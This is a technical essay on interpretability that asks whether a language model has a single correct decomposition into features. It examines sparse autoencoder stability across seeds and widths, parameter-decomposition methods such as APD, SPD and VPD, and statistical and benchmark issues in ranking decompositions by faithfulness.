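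The two dictionaries could describe the same structure at different levels of detail, since knowing the colour and shape is equivalent to knowing the combination. They conflict if one is taken to show that the network stores colour and shape separately, and the other that it stores each combination as a unit. An experimenter could test which is right by measuring how many dimensions the nine combinations vary along. If the network builds "blue square" by adding a blue direction to a square direction, they vary along only four, whereas nine unrelated directions could vary along eight. An experimenter could also change the colour component and check that the shape stays the same.

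Leask and colleagues looked for this kind of structure in a real dictionary by training a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are another SAE's decoder directions. The dictionary had 49,152 latents for GPT-2 small, and the meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, of which about four were active for each original latent. The latent for Albert Einstein split into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. The last part looks like another absorbed initial letter. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

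The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. A monist can take this as evidence that wide and narrow dictionaries describe the same underlying features, which the wide ones bundle together. But the meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the unexplained variance must come from limiting each latent to about four parts. Some may be specific to a single latent, such as the one for Einstein, in which case that latent can be divided but is more than the sum of the parts found so far. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

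### The same dictionary trained again

Differences between dictionaries of different widths can be explained by the width setting, but Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which determines an SAE's initial weights. Every run used the same activations in the same order and minimised the same loss, and no fact about the network makes one seed the right one.

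They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize their average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder direction and pairing by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. This standard is fairly generous, since it allows directions to differ by about 45 degrees. Even so, two SAEs with 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared only 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30%.

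Longer training increased the overlap, while wider dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. If wider dictionaries came closer to the network's one true list of features, we would expect them to overlap more.

The runs may not conflict, because each could be finding a different part of one long list of features. Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings, so a single run probably misses real features. If the runs are sampling one list, training more SAEs should eventually turn up every feature more than once. With nine runs, though, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. That proportion was falling slowly, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that falls to zero. Nine runs are too few to establish that limit, but there is no sign that the list is nearly complete.

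### Stable latents and shared subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer the monist a better reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2 with different seeds. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had a match in 5% or fewer.

The latents that reappeared contributed more to the reconstruction than those that didn't. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of these stable latents from the reconstruction, then groups of unstable latents four times as large to make up for their firing less often. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns such as fragments of words, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader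 meanings.

As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of latents that recurred fell sharply. The recurring latents therefore reflect something GPT-2 learned, not just how SAEs train. A monist who says these latents are the correct decomposition gives up the claim that any single dictionary is correct as a whole.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that although the individual directions of the unstable latents changed from seed to seed, the space they jointly spanned stayed much the same. Dictionaries from two seeds might therefore cover the same space and differ only in an arbitrary choice of axes, as two maps of a field might use differently rotated grids.

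This helps less the larger the region is. The unstable latents had an effective number of dimensions equal to 59–65% of that of the whole activation space, compared with 80–81% for stable latents. Even a random direction would have around 60% of its squared length in a subspace that large, so showing that two seeds share such a subspace is a much weaker result than showing that they share a plane.

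A test of the explanation used artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the SAEs found the plane itself. The result shows that features sharing a region can produce unstable latents, but it doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

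The artificial example also counts against treating the region as the correct unit. The data came only from 20 particular features in the plane, so the correct decomposition existed. The SAEs disagreed because they couldn't identify it. So disagreement between seeds doesn't establish pluralism, and a subspace that the seeds agree on may still have further parts.

More training did not remove the instability in GPT-2, where the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. An older type of SAE, which penalises the sum of activations instead of fixing how many latents are active, had almost no unstable latents. But with a similar number of active latents, it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the main type. The researchers avoided most of this loss of accuracy by pooling the latents from several runs and building a new dictionary from those that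 recurred most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

### Directions that stay close to random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual tests could detect a dictionary that had hardly learned its directions. They trained restricted SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They froze the decoder directions at their random initial values in one version and froze the encoder in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

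| Test | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Although these scores are close, the restricted SAEs are less accurate than the fully trained ones, leaving 21% of the variance unexplained instead of 15%. The soft-frozen version, which came closest to the fully trained SAEs, also isn't really random. A latent that starts in a direction $u$ perpendicular to a real feature $v$ can move to $0.8u + 0.6v$ without breaking the rule, which gives it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. That may be enough to detect the feature and influence it. The scores therefore don't show that every new set of random directions would give another, incompatible dictionary that works about as well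 as a learned one.

This suggests another explanation for the disagreement between seeds. Suppose a second SAE starts from an unrelated direction $u'$ and moves to $0.8u' + 0.6v$. Both latents track the same feature, but their cosine similarity is only $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, so a comparison of seeds that requires 0.7 for a match would count them as different. Korznikov and colleagues observed that the decoder directions of ordinary SAEs also stay near their starting points, so some apparent disagreement may come from inaccurate copies of one feature, though how much is unknown.

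Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, some much more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

This result is compatible with monism, since the data had one correct decomposition. But a monist can't infer from a dictionary's good reconstruction that its latents belong to that decomposition, because most of them didn't in this experiment.

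## Weight decompositions that are exact in one respect and approximate in another

Sparse dictionaries leave part of a language model's activations unexplained, whereas one can always write a weight matrix exactly as a sum of simpler matrices. Parameter decomposition builds on this fact, but a decomposition that sums exactly to the weights can still be approximate in other respects.

### What the components have to do

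Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the approach with a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They split the vector of a network's weights into components, which are vectors of the same length. The components have to meet three requirements:

- They sum to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
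- Each is simple, meaning that it involves few layers and has low rank in each.

A rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, has the form $uv^\top$. It maps an activation $h$ to $(v \cdot h)\,u$, so its output depends only on the component of $h$ along $v$ and is always a multiple of $u$.

Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons spread across several layers. Braun and colleagues expect a single component to hold this knowledge. Removing that component should change the output only on inputs that require the fact.

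They call the first requirement faithfulness. It is a weak condition by itself, because a list of every neuron's weights also sums exactly to the original weights. They reject such a list as needlessly long and say it doesn't reflect the network's deeper structure.

APD finds components by using gradients to estimate how much each one matters on a given input. It then trains the $k$ that matter most to reproduce the output without the others. One test used a small network that compresses five features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. The expected answer is one component per feature, each holding one column of the weight matrix. APD found five components with almost exactly the right directions but only 89% of the right length. Since the components still summed to the original weights, the missing length must have been in components that belonged to other features.

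### Two exact ways to split one matrix

The 2×2 identity matrix, which simply copies its input, shows why an exact sum doesn't settle the matter:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The first sum splits the matrix along the axes and the second along the diagonals. Both are exact, and all four parts have rank one, so only the requirement to use few components per input can distinguish between them. The input (1, 0) needs only one axis component, because the other one outputs zero, but it needs both diagonal components, which output (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The input (1, 1) needs both axis components but only one diagonal component.

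Which sum is better therefore depends on the inputs. If all the inputs lie on the axes, the first is better. If half lie on the axes and half on the diagonals, both sums need 1.5 components on average, so neither is better.

One way to break the tie is to treat the matrix as a single component. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) inserted an identity matrix into the middle of the five-feature network, and their method returned two rank-one parts that summed to it. They expected the network to need both parts on almost every input. In a similar case, they argue that the directions of such parts don't matter, because parts that are always used together form a single component. Grouping the parts this way restores a unique answer, but someone has to decide how often two parts must be used together to count as one.

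### From random removals to the worst ones

The sum requirement is also easy to game. The four matrices above add up to twice the identity, so adding a fifth component, minus the identity, makes the total exact. If we then declare that each of the four kinds of input needs only its own matrix and that no input needs the fifth, the decomposition gives the right output with one component per input, which beats both legitimate decompositions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the general version, in effect a lookup table, with one invented component for every training input and one more, never used, that corrects the total.

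We can rule this out by requiring the output to stay correct when any combination of the unneeded components is removed, not just when all of them are. Suppose the input is (1, 0) and we keep only the component it needs and the first diagonal component. The output is then (1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5) = (1.5, 0.5), which is wrong.

Bushnaq and colleagues' method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), tests such combinations at random. It also replaces APD's full-length vectors with rank-one subcomponents of single weight matrices, which saves memory, and leaves the grouping of subcomponents into components for later. Small trained networks predict each subcomponent's causal importance $g$ on the current input. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask:

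$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

Here $r$ is random. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays whole, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink to any fraction of its size. Training penalises both importance and changes in the output, so a subcomponent should keep a high importance only if the network needs it. Researchers no longer have to guess $k$. In the five-feature network, the components had about 99% of the right length.

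APD and SPD decompose another small network differently. The network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. APD split the neurons' output matrix into 100 components, roughly one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that appear to work together, so Bushnaq and colleagues count the whole matrix as one component of rank 50. They had not known which result to expect. They concluded, partly because some of APD's components mixed in other functions, that APD's result was wrong and that a badly chosen $k$ had caused the error.

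SPD also split the matrix into roughly one part per function when the penalty on importance was too high. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that this splitting largely disappears if masks can't fall below zero. A monist would hope that disagreements end this way, with one of the two answers proving to be an artefact of the method.

Random removals rarely include the combination that changes the output most. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduces adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which therefore also searches for values of $r$ that change the output as much as possible. Training with both random and adversarial removals accounts for average and worst-case error, the same two options as for causal abstraction.

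VPD also penalizes parts that are used often, because rank is an imperfect measure of simplicity. In one theoretical network, 64 separate circuits fall into groups of eight, only one circuit is used at a time, and the weights of each group sum to a rank-one matrix. This network can be decomposed exactly into either eight or 64 rank-one matrices, and each input needs only one matrix in either case, so both decompositions meet APD's three requirements equally well.

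Under the new penalty, a part that the network needs $n$ times is penalized by about $n\log_2(1+n)$. If the network needs each of eight circuits 125 times, the penalty is about 9,970 for one merged matrix and about 6,980 for the eight separate circuits, so the finer division is penalized less. The researchers say they are not confident that this penalty is the best choice.

The requirements can also conflict. Bushnaq and colleagues say that in practice they weight each one by how much they care about it and minimise the total.

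### A language model in rank-one pieces

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters. They divided 24 of its weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one subcomponents, leaving out the matrices that convert between tokens and activations. By the end of training, 9,972 subcomponents had non-negligible average importance, and the model needed about 205 of them at each token.

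The sum is exact by definition because VPD puts whatever the subcomponents miss into a remainder for each matrix, much as an error node holds a dictionary's residual. Unlike an error node, the remainder is supposed to be unnecessary, and VPD trains the model to work without it. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts of its weights. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model needed to reach the same loss.

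| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, no remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded subcomponents shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

Dropping the remainder degrades the network's performance only a little, but dropping the subcomponents that the method marks as unneeded degrades it much more. The claim that 205 subcomponents are enough is therefore only approximately true.

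This approximation is less close than some others, but errors passed on from earlier layers affect it less. The researchers also trained transcoders to reproduce the model's output when they replace its MLP layers. With the original activations as input, the best of these raised the loss by only 0.18. Transcoders trained on the original activations raised it by 2.9 to 3.5 when each one received activations that already contained the errors of earlier replacements. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 under either condition. Transcoders trained with the errors present did badly without them, which suggests that they had learned to compensate for one another's errors as well as to imitate each layer.

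### Removals that should not matter

The random test looks much better than a search for the worst case. The researchers kept the needed subcomponents intact and used gradient ascent to find harmful ways of shrinking the others, with the same settings for all 128 passages in a batch. They then measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions:

| Search steps | KL divergence |
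|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the altered model gave equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary, the divergence would be at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the model's predictions are therefore far worse than uniform guessing, even though the search has changed only subcomponents that supposedly don't matter.

However, perfect robustness may be the wrong goal. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add a little noise to an output, either +0.001 or −0.001 at random. The noise mostly cancels, to a total of around 0.1. A search that removes all the negative contributions leaves about 5,000 positive ones, which add up to 5. That sum would wreck the output even if the decomposition had correctly identified every circuit.

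Using the same settings for a whole batch is meant to prevent this, because a pattern that exploits the noise in one passage is unlikely to work on the others. The researchers think VPD could become substantially more robust, so they don't attribute the failures to noise alone. They haven't settled how much robustness a decomposition needs, but they suggest considering which removals people would want to make, such as erasing a model's knowledge of biology, and on which inputs.

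This is sensible advice for someone who wants to edit a model, but a monist would need to separate real faults from exploited noise without appealing to anyone's purposes.

### The same number of parts, but different parts

VPD does better than dictionaries on one test of stability. Repeating the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many initial subcomponents (from about 19,500 to 156,000) left roughly 6,500 to 7,000 live each time, meaning active at least once per million tokens. (The figure of 9,972 uses a different cut-off.) Accuracy and sparsity also hardly changed. The number of live transcoder latents, by contrast, grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

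The difference comes from the requirement about removals. A transcoder can give each narrow kind of input its own latent, because switched-off latents don't interfere. But unneeded subcomponents can remain partly switched on during training, so surplus copies would spoil the output, as they did in the cheating decomposition of the identity matrix.

But the number of parts can stay the same while the parts themselves change. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix splits into two rank-one parts along any pair of perpendicular axes. The researchers also found that only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one close match in the largest, compared with 57% of latents in an equivalent comparison of transcoders. This is evidence against splitting, but a subcomponent with no close match also counts as unsplit.

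Comparing random seeds tests the parts more directly. For each part in one run, the researchers found the most similar part in another run and averaged these cosine similarities:

| Parts compared | Similarity across seeds | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that subcomponents read | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Directions that subcomponents write | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Whole subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |
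| Latents of transcoders trained on the model's output | 0.44 | |
| Latents of transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 | |

The 0.28 understates how closely the individual directions match, because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their reading and writing directions. If both directions had a similarity of 0.53, the product would be 0.28. The average also does not show how the matches are distributed. It could be 0.28 if 27% of subcomponents returned exactly and the rest matched no better than before training, or if nearly all of them returned in a distorted form.

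The monist might reply that subcomponents that always work together can rotate freely, like the parts of the identity matrix, and that only whole components should be expected to recur. The researchers grouped subcomponents into components and found a similarity of 0.32, hardly any higher. But they had not tuned the grouping carefully, and it depends on a setting $\alpha$ that penalises complex components. With 10,000 groups, two equally common subcomponents merge if $\alpha$ is below about 6.6 when they coincide half the time, or below about 60 when they coincide 90% of the time.

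*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* expresses doubt that one correct set of components exists and suggests there may be a space of equally good ones. As with SAEs, disagreement between seeds doesn't establish this, because decompositions that fail so badly under adversarial search could be different rough versions of a single answer. High agreement wouldn't prove that a single answer exists either, since transcoders trained on each layer's activations agree much better across seeds but still split features as they get larger.

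### Do mechanisms add up in the weights?

All three methods assume that a network's weights are the sum of its mechanisms. Braun and colleagues point out that training changes the weights as one vector, so it is natural to look for mechanisms in the same space. The zero vector computes nothing and the full vector performs the network's whole computation, so vectors in between might perform part of it. These are good reasons to look for mechanisms in weight space, but they don't show that the mechanisms add up to the weights. VPD's exact sum doesn't show this either, because its remainder would make any set of matrices add up to the original weights.

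Subcomponents whose weights sum to the original matrix may still have effects that don't simply add. An attention layer multiplies the outputs of its query and key matrices to decide which earlier tokens to attend to, so splitting each matrix into a sum produces a term for every pair of one query and one key subcomponent. In one layer of the language model, 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents make 720 pairs. One of these pairs accounts for much of the attention to recent tokens, across several attention heads. The researchers say they have not yet explained how subcomponents interact in the MLP layers, where the nonlinear functions make the effects harder to separate.

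A weaker requirement than addition would be that every removal of mechanisms must correspond to some setting of the network's weights. Even this excludes some dictionaries. Suppose a transcoder imitates the identity matrix with a separate latent for each of the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Switching off the first latent makes the output for (1, 0) zero and leaves the other three outputs unchanged. No matrix can do that. Since (1, 0) is half the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1), any matrix that copies those two must also copy (1, 0).

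The methods' stronger assumption is that the settings also add:

$$\theta_{ABC} = \theta_{AB} + \theta_C$$

Here $\theta_{AB}$ is the setting that keeps A and B, and other subscripts work the same way. Suppose an output neuron averages the estimates of three mechanisms, with weight 1/3 each. If removing mechanisms means averaging those that remain, then $\theta_{AB}$ is (1/2, 1/2, 0) and $\theta_C$ is (0, 0, 1). Each removal corresponds to a setting of the weights, but the two settings add up to (1/2, 1/2, 1) instead of the original (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

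A defender of addition can reply that removing C just sets its weight to zero, which gives (1/3, 1/3, 0), and that raising the other weights to 1/2 is a separate repair. A critic can answer that the neuron's function is to average its inputs, and that it no longer does so with those weights. They agree about every weight and output but disagree about what it means to remove a mechanism.

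## Does ranking by faithfulness give a winner, a tie or neither?

The available decompositions of language models are all imperfect, so a monist who wants to call one of them the closest to correct has to rank them. A ranking can fail to separate two decompositions for quite different reasons, though people tend to call the two tied whatever the reason.

### Equal, indistinguishable or incomparable

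Two decompositions are equal on a measure if their true scores are the same. They are indistinguishable if the tests so far can't establish which true score is higher. They are incomparable if each is better on some relevant measure and nothing settles how to weigh the measures against each other. One can tell these apart by asking what would change the result:

| Relation | After more tests | After a slight improvement to one |
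|---|---|---|
| Equal | Still equal | The improved one leads |
| Indistinguishable | Usually one leads | Often still indistinguishable |
| Incomparable | Still incomparable | Usually still incomparable |

A true tie for the most faithful decomposition would favour pluralism, but scores that are merely too close to tell apart aren't evidence for either side, because they mostly reflect too little testing.

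A single continuous measure will rarely produce an exact tie between imperfect decompositions. Two SAEs trained separately almost never have exactly the same FVU, so if someone compares ten of them, one will almost certainly come first. This is little evidence for monism, because it would happen whether or not monism was true. Ranking the SAEs by their exact training time would also produce a winner. Ten SAEs trained on a network with random weights would also include one with the lowest FVU, although that network has learned nothing.

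If there are infinitely many candidates, there may be no winner even on one measure. For example, if widening a dictionary always lowers its FVU slightly, then for every dictionary there is a wider one with a lower FVU.

Exact ties occur when the measure is coarse or when several explanations score perfectly. The small AND network allowed only 32 interventions, so its IIA could take only 33 values. The XOR networks had thousands of explanations with perfect scores, and the absorbed and unabsorbed dictionaries for words starting with S all had an FVU of 0. Adding a little random error to each of those tied explanations would produce a winner, but wouldn't make that explanation any more correct.

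A lead is better evidence for monism if it is large and survives changes to the measure and the interventions. Small leads often don't.

### A ranking that reverses

Suppose decomposition A is wrong by 10 on a tenth of interventions and exact on the rest, while B is always wrong by 2. Four reasonable measures of error split evenly between them:

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 1 | 2 | A |
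| Exact matches | 90% | 0% | A |
| Root mean square error | 3.2 | 2 | B |
| Worst error | 10 | 2 | B |

The root mean square squares each error before averaging and takes the square root afterwards, so large errors count for more. With a general power $p$ in place of the square, A's error is $(0.1 \times 10^p)^{1/p}$ and B's is still 2. A is better for $p$ below about 1.43 and B is better above it. They tie exactly at the crossover, but nobody would have an independent reason to choose that power.

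The choice of interventions can also reverse the ranking, even though the network and both decompositions stay the same. If the interventions on which A fails make up 30% of the tests instead of 10%, A's mean error rises to 3, and B is better on the mean as well. At 20%, A and B have the same mean error.

A monist could avoid these choices by saying that one decomposition beats another only if it is at least as accurate on every intervention and more accurate on some. No measure that penalises errors could then rank the winner lower. But A is more accurate on 90% of interventions and B on the other 10%, so neither wins by this standard.

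A and B are not tied either, because any improvement to A would break a tie. If someone improves A so that it is wrong by 9 instead of 10 on its bad interventions, the new version beats the old one but still neither beats B nor loses to it.

The monist could also combine the two decompositions, as Pîslar and colleagues combined algorithms that each fitted some inputs. A decomposition that follows A where A is exact and B elsewhere is wrong by 2 on a tenth of interventions, so it is at least as good as both on all four measures. But it is more complicated and needs a rule for predicting where A will fail, so the monist would have replaced a conflict between measures of error with one between error and simplicity.

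### How many interventions it takes to separate two scores

Researchers usually estimate IIA from a sample, so luck can put two decompositions in the wrong order. Suppose one scores 0.86 and the other 0.84, each on its own 500 independent interventions. The standard error of the difference, which is roughly how much it would vary from sample to sample, is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{500} + \frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{500}} \approx 0.023$$

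The observed difference of 0.02 is less than one standard error, so it is very weak evidence that the first decomposition is better. A difference of 0.02 would need about 2,450 interventions for each decomposition to reach the usual 95% confidence.

If both decompositions make predictions about the same interventions, testing them on the same 500 can be much more informative. Suppose both pass 415 of them, only the first passes 15, only the second passes 5, and both fail the rest. The scores are still 0.86 and 0.84, but the decompositions differ on only 20 interventions, and the first passes 15 of those. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

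Asiaee recommends paired comparisons like this one as part of a general method for putting error bars on IIA and similar scores. The researcher begins by stating which inputs and interventions the claim is about. The score then has a definite true value $\theta$, its average over that whole population. If the researcher fixes the number of interventions $n$ in advance, the sample average $\hat{\theta}_n$ satisfies the following with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

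$$|\hat{\theta}_n - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 500 interventions and 95% confidence, the right side is about 0.061.

This guarantee no longer holds if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good, since each check is another chance for the score to look good by luck. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, contain $\theta$ at every sample size simultaneously. The simplest kind divides the 5% risk of error among all possible sample sizes, in shares that shrink as $1/n^2$. The researcher can then check as often as desired, but the interval is wider, at ±0.129 instead of ±0.061 after 500 interventions.

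A more efficient kind of confidence sequence tests each candidate value $m$ for $\theta$ with a betting game. An imaginary gambler starts with one coin and, before each intervention, bets that the score will fall above or below $m$. If $m$ is the true value, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever turning one coin into 20. The method rules out every $m$ at which the gambler reaches 20 coins. When scores vary little between interventions, the gambler gets there sooner for wrong values of $m$, so the interval shrinks faster. In Asiaee's experiments, this method needed 10 to 30 times fewer interventions to establish that a score was above a chosen level.

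The method also lets researchers sample likely failures more often and still estimate the mean error over the original population. Suppose A's bad interventions make up 10% of the population, but a researcher samples them 30% of the time. Multiplying the error on each bad intervention by 1/3, and on each of the others by 9/7, brings A's mean error back from 3 to 1. The weights are calculated from the 10% share, so they can't show whether that share was right.

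Whether two decompositions are distinguishable can depend on the type of confidence interval. Asiaee compressed a network that recognises handwritten digits, reducing one layer from 512 units to 256, once by merging units and once by removing half of them at random. In a paired comparison, the two versions differed by 0.033. The simple interval around that difference was ±0.067, wide enough to include zero, while the betting interval was ±0.016, which excludes it. Both intervals are valid, but the betting interval makes better use of the data.

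In the same experiments, the ranking may have reversed when interchange interventions swapped fewer units. With 128 units left, removing the units whose activations varied least scored 0.49 and merging scored 0.48 when each intervention swapped about half of the units. When each swapped about a tenth of them, merging scored 0.96 and removal 0.92. But each score in the first test has an error of ±0.046, so removal's lead of 0.01 is far too small to show that it was ahead there.

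Comparing more decompositions makes it more likely that one will look best by chance. If 20 decompositions all have a true IIA of 0.85 and researchers test each on its own 500 interventions, the best will score about 0.88 on average, so a tie would look like a win. As one remedy, Asiaee suggests dividing the 5% risk among the candidates, which widens every interval.

### Close scores do not form a tie

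Treating indistinguishable decompositions as tied for first place can give inconsistent results. Suppose three decompositions score 0.86, 0.83 and 0.80 on separate sets of 500 interventions. Two scores are distinguishable at 95% confidence if they differ by about 2 standard errors. The first and second differ by 1.3 standard errors and the second and third by 1.2, so both pairs count as tied. But the first and third differ by 2.5 standard errors, so they are not tied with each other.

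"Too close to tell apart" isn't transitive. The first decomposition can be too close to the second to tell apart, and the second too close to the third, even when the first and third can be told apart. Closeness therefore can't sort decompositions into groups of equals, and there is no answer to whether the decomposition with 0.83 shares first place or second place. Larger samples would probably separate all three, but a new decomposition with a score between two of theirs could bring the problem back.

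### What real measures disagree about

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, evaluated more than 200 SAEs with eight metrics. The SAEs covered seven designs and a range of widths and sparsities. Besides reconstruction and absorption, the metrics include:

- Sparse probing, which tests whether one or a few latents can detect a given concept.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR), which trains a classifier on biased data, such as text in which profession and gender always go together. It then sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the bias disappears.
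- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which sets the latents that matter most for one category to zero and checks that classifiers for other categories still work.
- RAVEL, which tries to change one fact in the model's output but not related ones, for instance placing Paris in Japan while its people still speak French.

No design scored best on every metric. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of detail at once, scored best on five of the eight metrics at typical sparsity but reconstructed activations less well than two other designs. The p-annealing design did better than the Gated design on absorption but worse on how well the model predicts text when it runs on reconstructions. Increasing the width generally improved reconstruction and the interpretability of individual latents, but made absorption and SCR worse for most designs.

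A monist can fairly object that some of these metrics don't measure faithfulness. For example, a network may use a feature that matches no human concept, and sparse probing doesn't reward a dictionary for capturing it. But the conflicting rankings of Gated and p-annealing are harder to dismiss, because both metrics measure part of what a monist means by faithfulness. One measures how much of the computation the reconstruction preserves, and the other measures whether the latents divide that computation along features the network uses.

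Karvonen and colleagues argue that no single score can meaningfully combine their metrics. The metrics differ in scale and noise, and any weighting would be arbitrary because users care about different things.

Before treating a disagreement between metrics as incomparability, one has to check that the metrics work. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examines six of the evaluations in the suite, which he helped to create. He ran each one five times on a single SAE, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. From the spread he calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, with one run each, for the difference to be reliable:

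| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing with 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents set to zero | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents set to zero | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On the last of these, two SAEs would have to differ by almost as much as the average score itself.

Chanin also trained four slightly different Matryoshka designs with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably separated differences between the designs from noise, and four of those measured reconstruction. On nine of the other 27 metrics, each seed gave a different best design, which is roughly what chance would produce. If the best design for each seed were random, all three seeds would disagree with probability $3/4 \times 2/4 = 37.5\%$, or on about ten of the 27 metrics.

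He measured agreement between metrics with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average correlation was 0.44 for SAEs with very different designs, but 0.08 for the similar Matryoshka SAEs. Noisy measures of one underlying quality would produce this pattern, but so would measures of different qualities that happen to improve together when a design is much better.

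To find out which metrics are reliable, Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. He compared 35 trained SAEs with an ideal one, whose latents had the right directions and exactly the right strengths for the 4,096 most common features. With ten latents set to zero, the ideal SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained ones. With 500 set to zero, SAEs whose directions matched the true features more closely tended to get lower SCR scores (a correlation of −0.64). Chanin recommends abandoning both SCR and TPP. Some of the disagreement in SAEBench therefore comes from bad metrics and doesn't support pluralism.

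Even comparing SAEs with the true features did not produce a single ranking. Chanin scored each SAE on whether its directions were right and whether its latents activated on the right inputs. The ideal SAE gets a perfect score on both. As SAEs used more latents per input, the direction score stayed high, but for most designs the activation score peaked and then fell. The best sparsity therefore depends on which score is used.

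So a network could have exactly one correct decomposition even if its imperfect decompositions have no common ranking. In that case, knowing that a correct decomposition exists would not help a monist decide which imperfect one is closest to it.

### Pricing the residual in bits

Simplicity and accuracy can be put on a common scale by measuring both in bits. Suppose someone sends an activation to a colleague who already has the dictionary. The sender transmits which latents are active and how strongly, then the residual needed to correct the reconstruction. By this measure, the better dictionary gives the shorter total message. Some SAEBench researchers explored an evaluation based on description length, but it isn't one of the benchmark's eight metrics.

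An exact real number would take infinitely many bits, so the sender has to tolerate some error. Information theory gives the minimum cost if the residual is Gaussian, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $n$ independent dimensions and a tolerated mean squared error of $D$ per dimension. If $C$ is the number of bits spent on the latents, then:

$$\text{total} = C + \frac{n}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}$$

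If $\sigma^2$ is already below $D$, the residual costs nothing and the total is $C$.

Suppose there are 100 dimensions, each with a variance of 1. Dictionary A uses 60 bits for its latents and leaves a residual variance of 0.20. Dictionary B uses 120 bits and leaves a residual variance of 0.05.

| Tolerated error | A | B | No dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 276 | 236 | 332 |
| 0.10 | 110 | 120 | 166 |

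B wins at the stricter tolerance and A at the looser one. The ranking changes at an error of about 0.087. Bits put the latents and the residual on the same scale, but their relative weight depends on a tolerance that someone has to choose.

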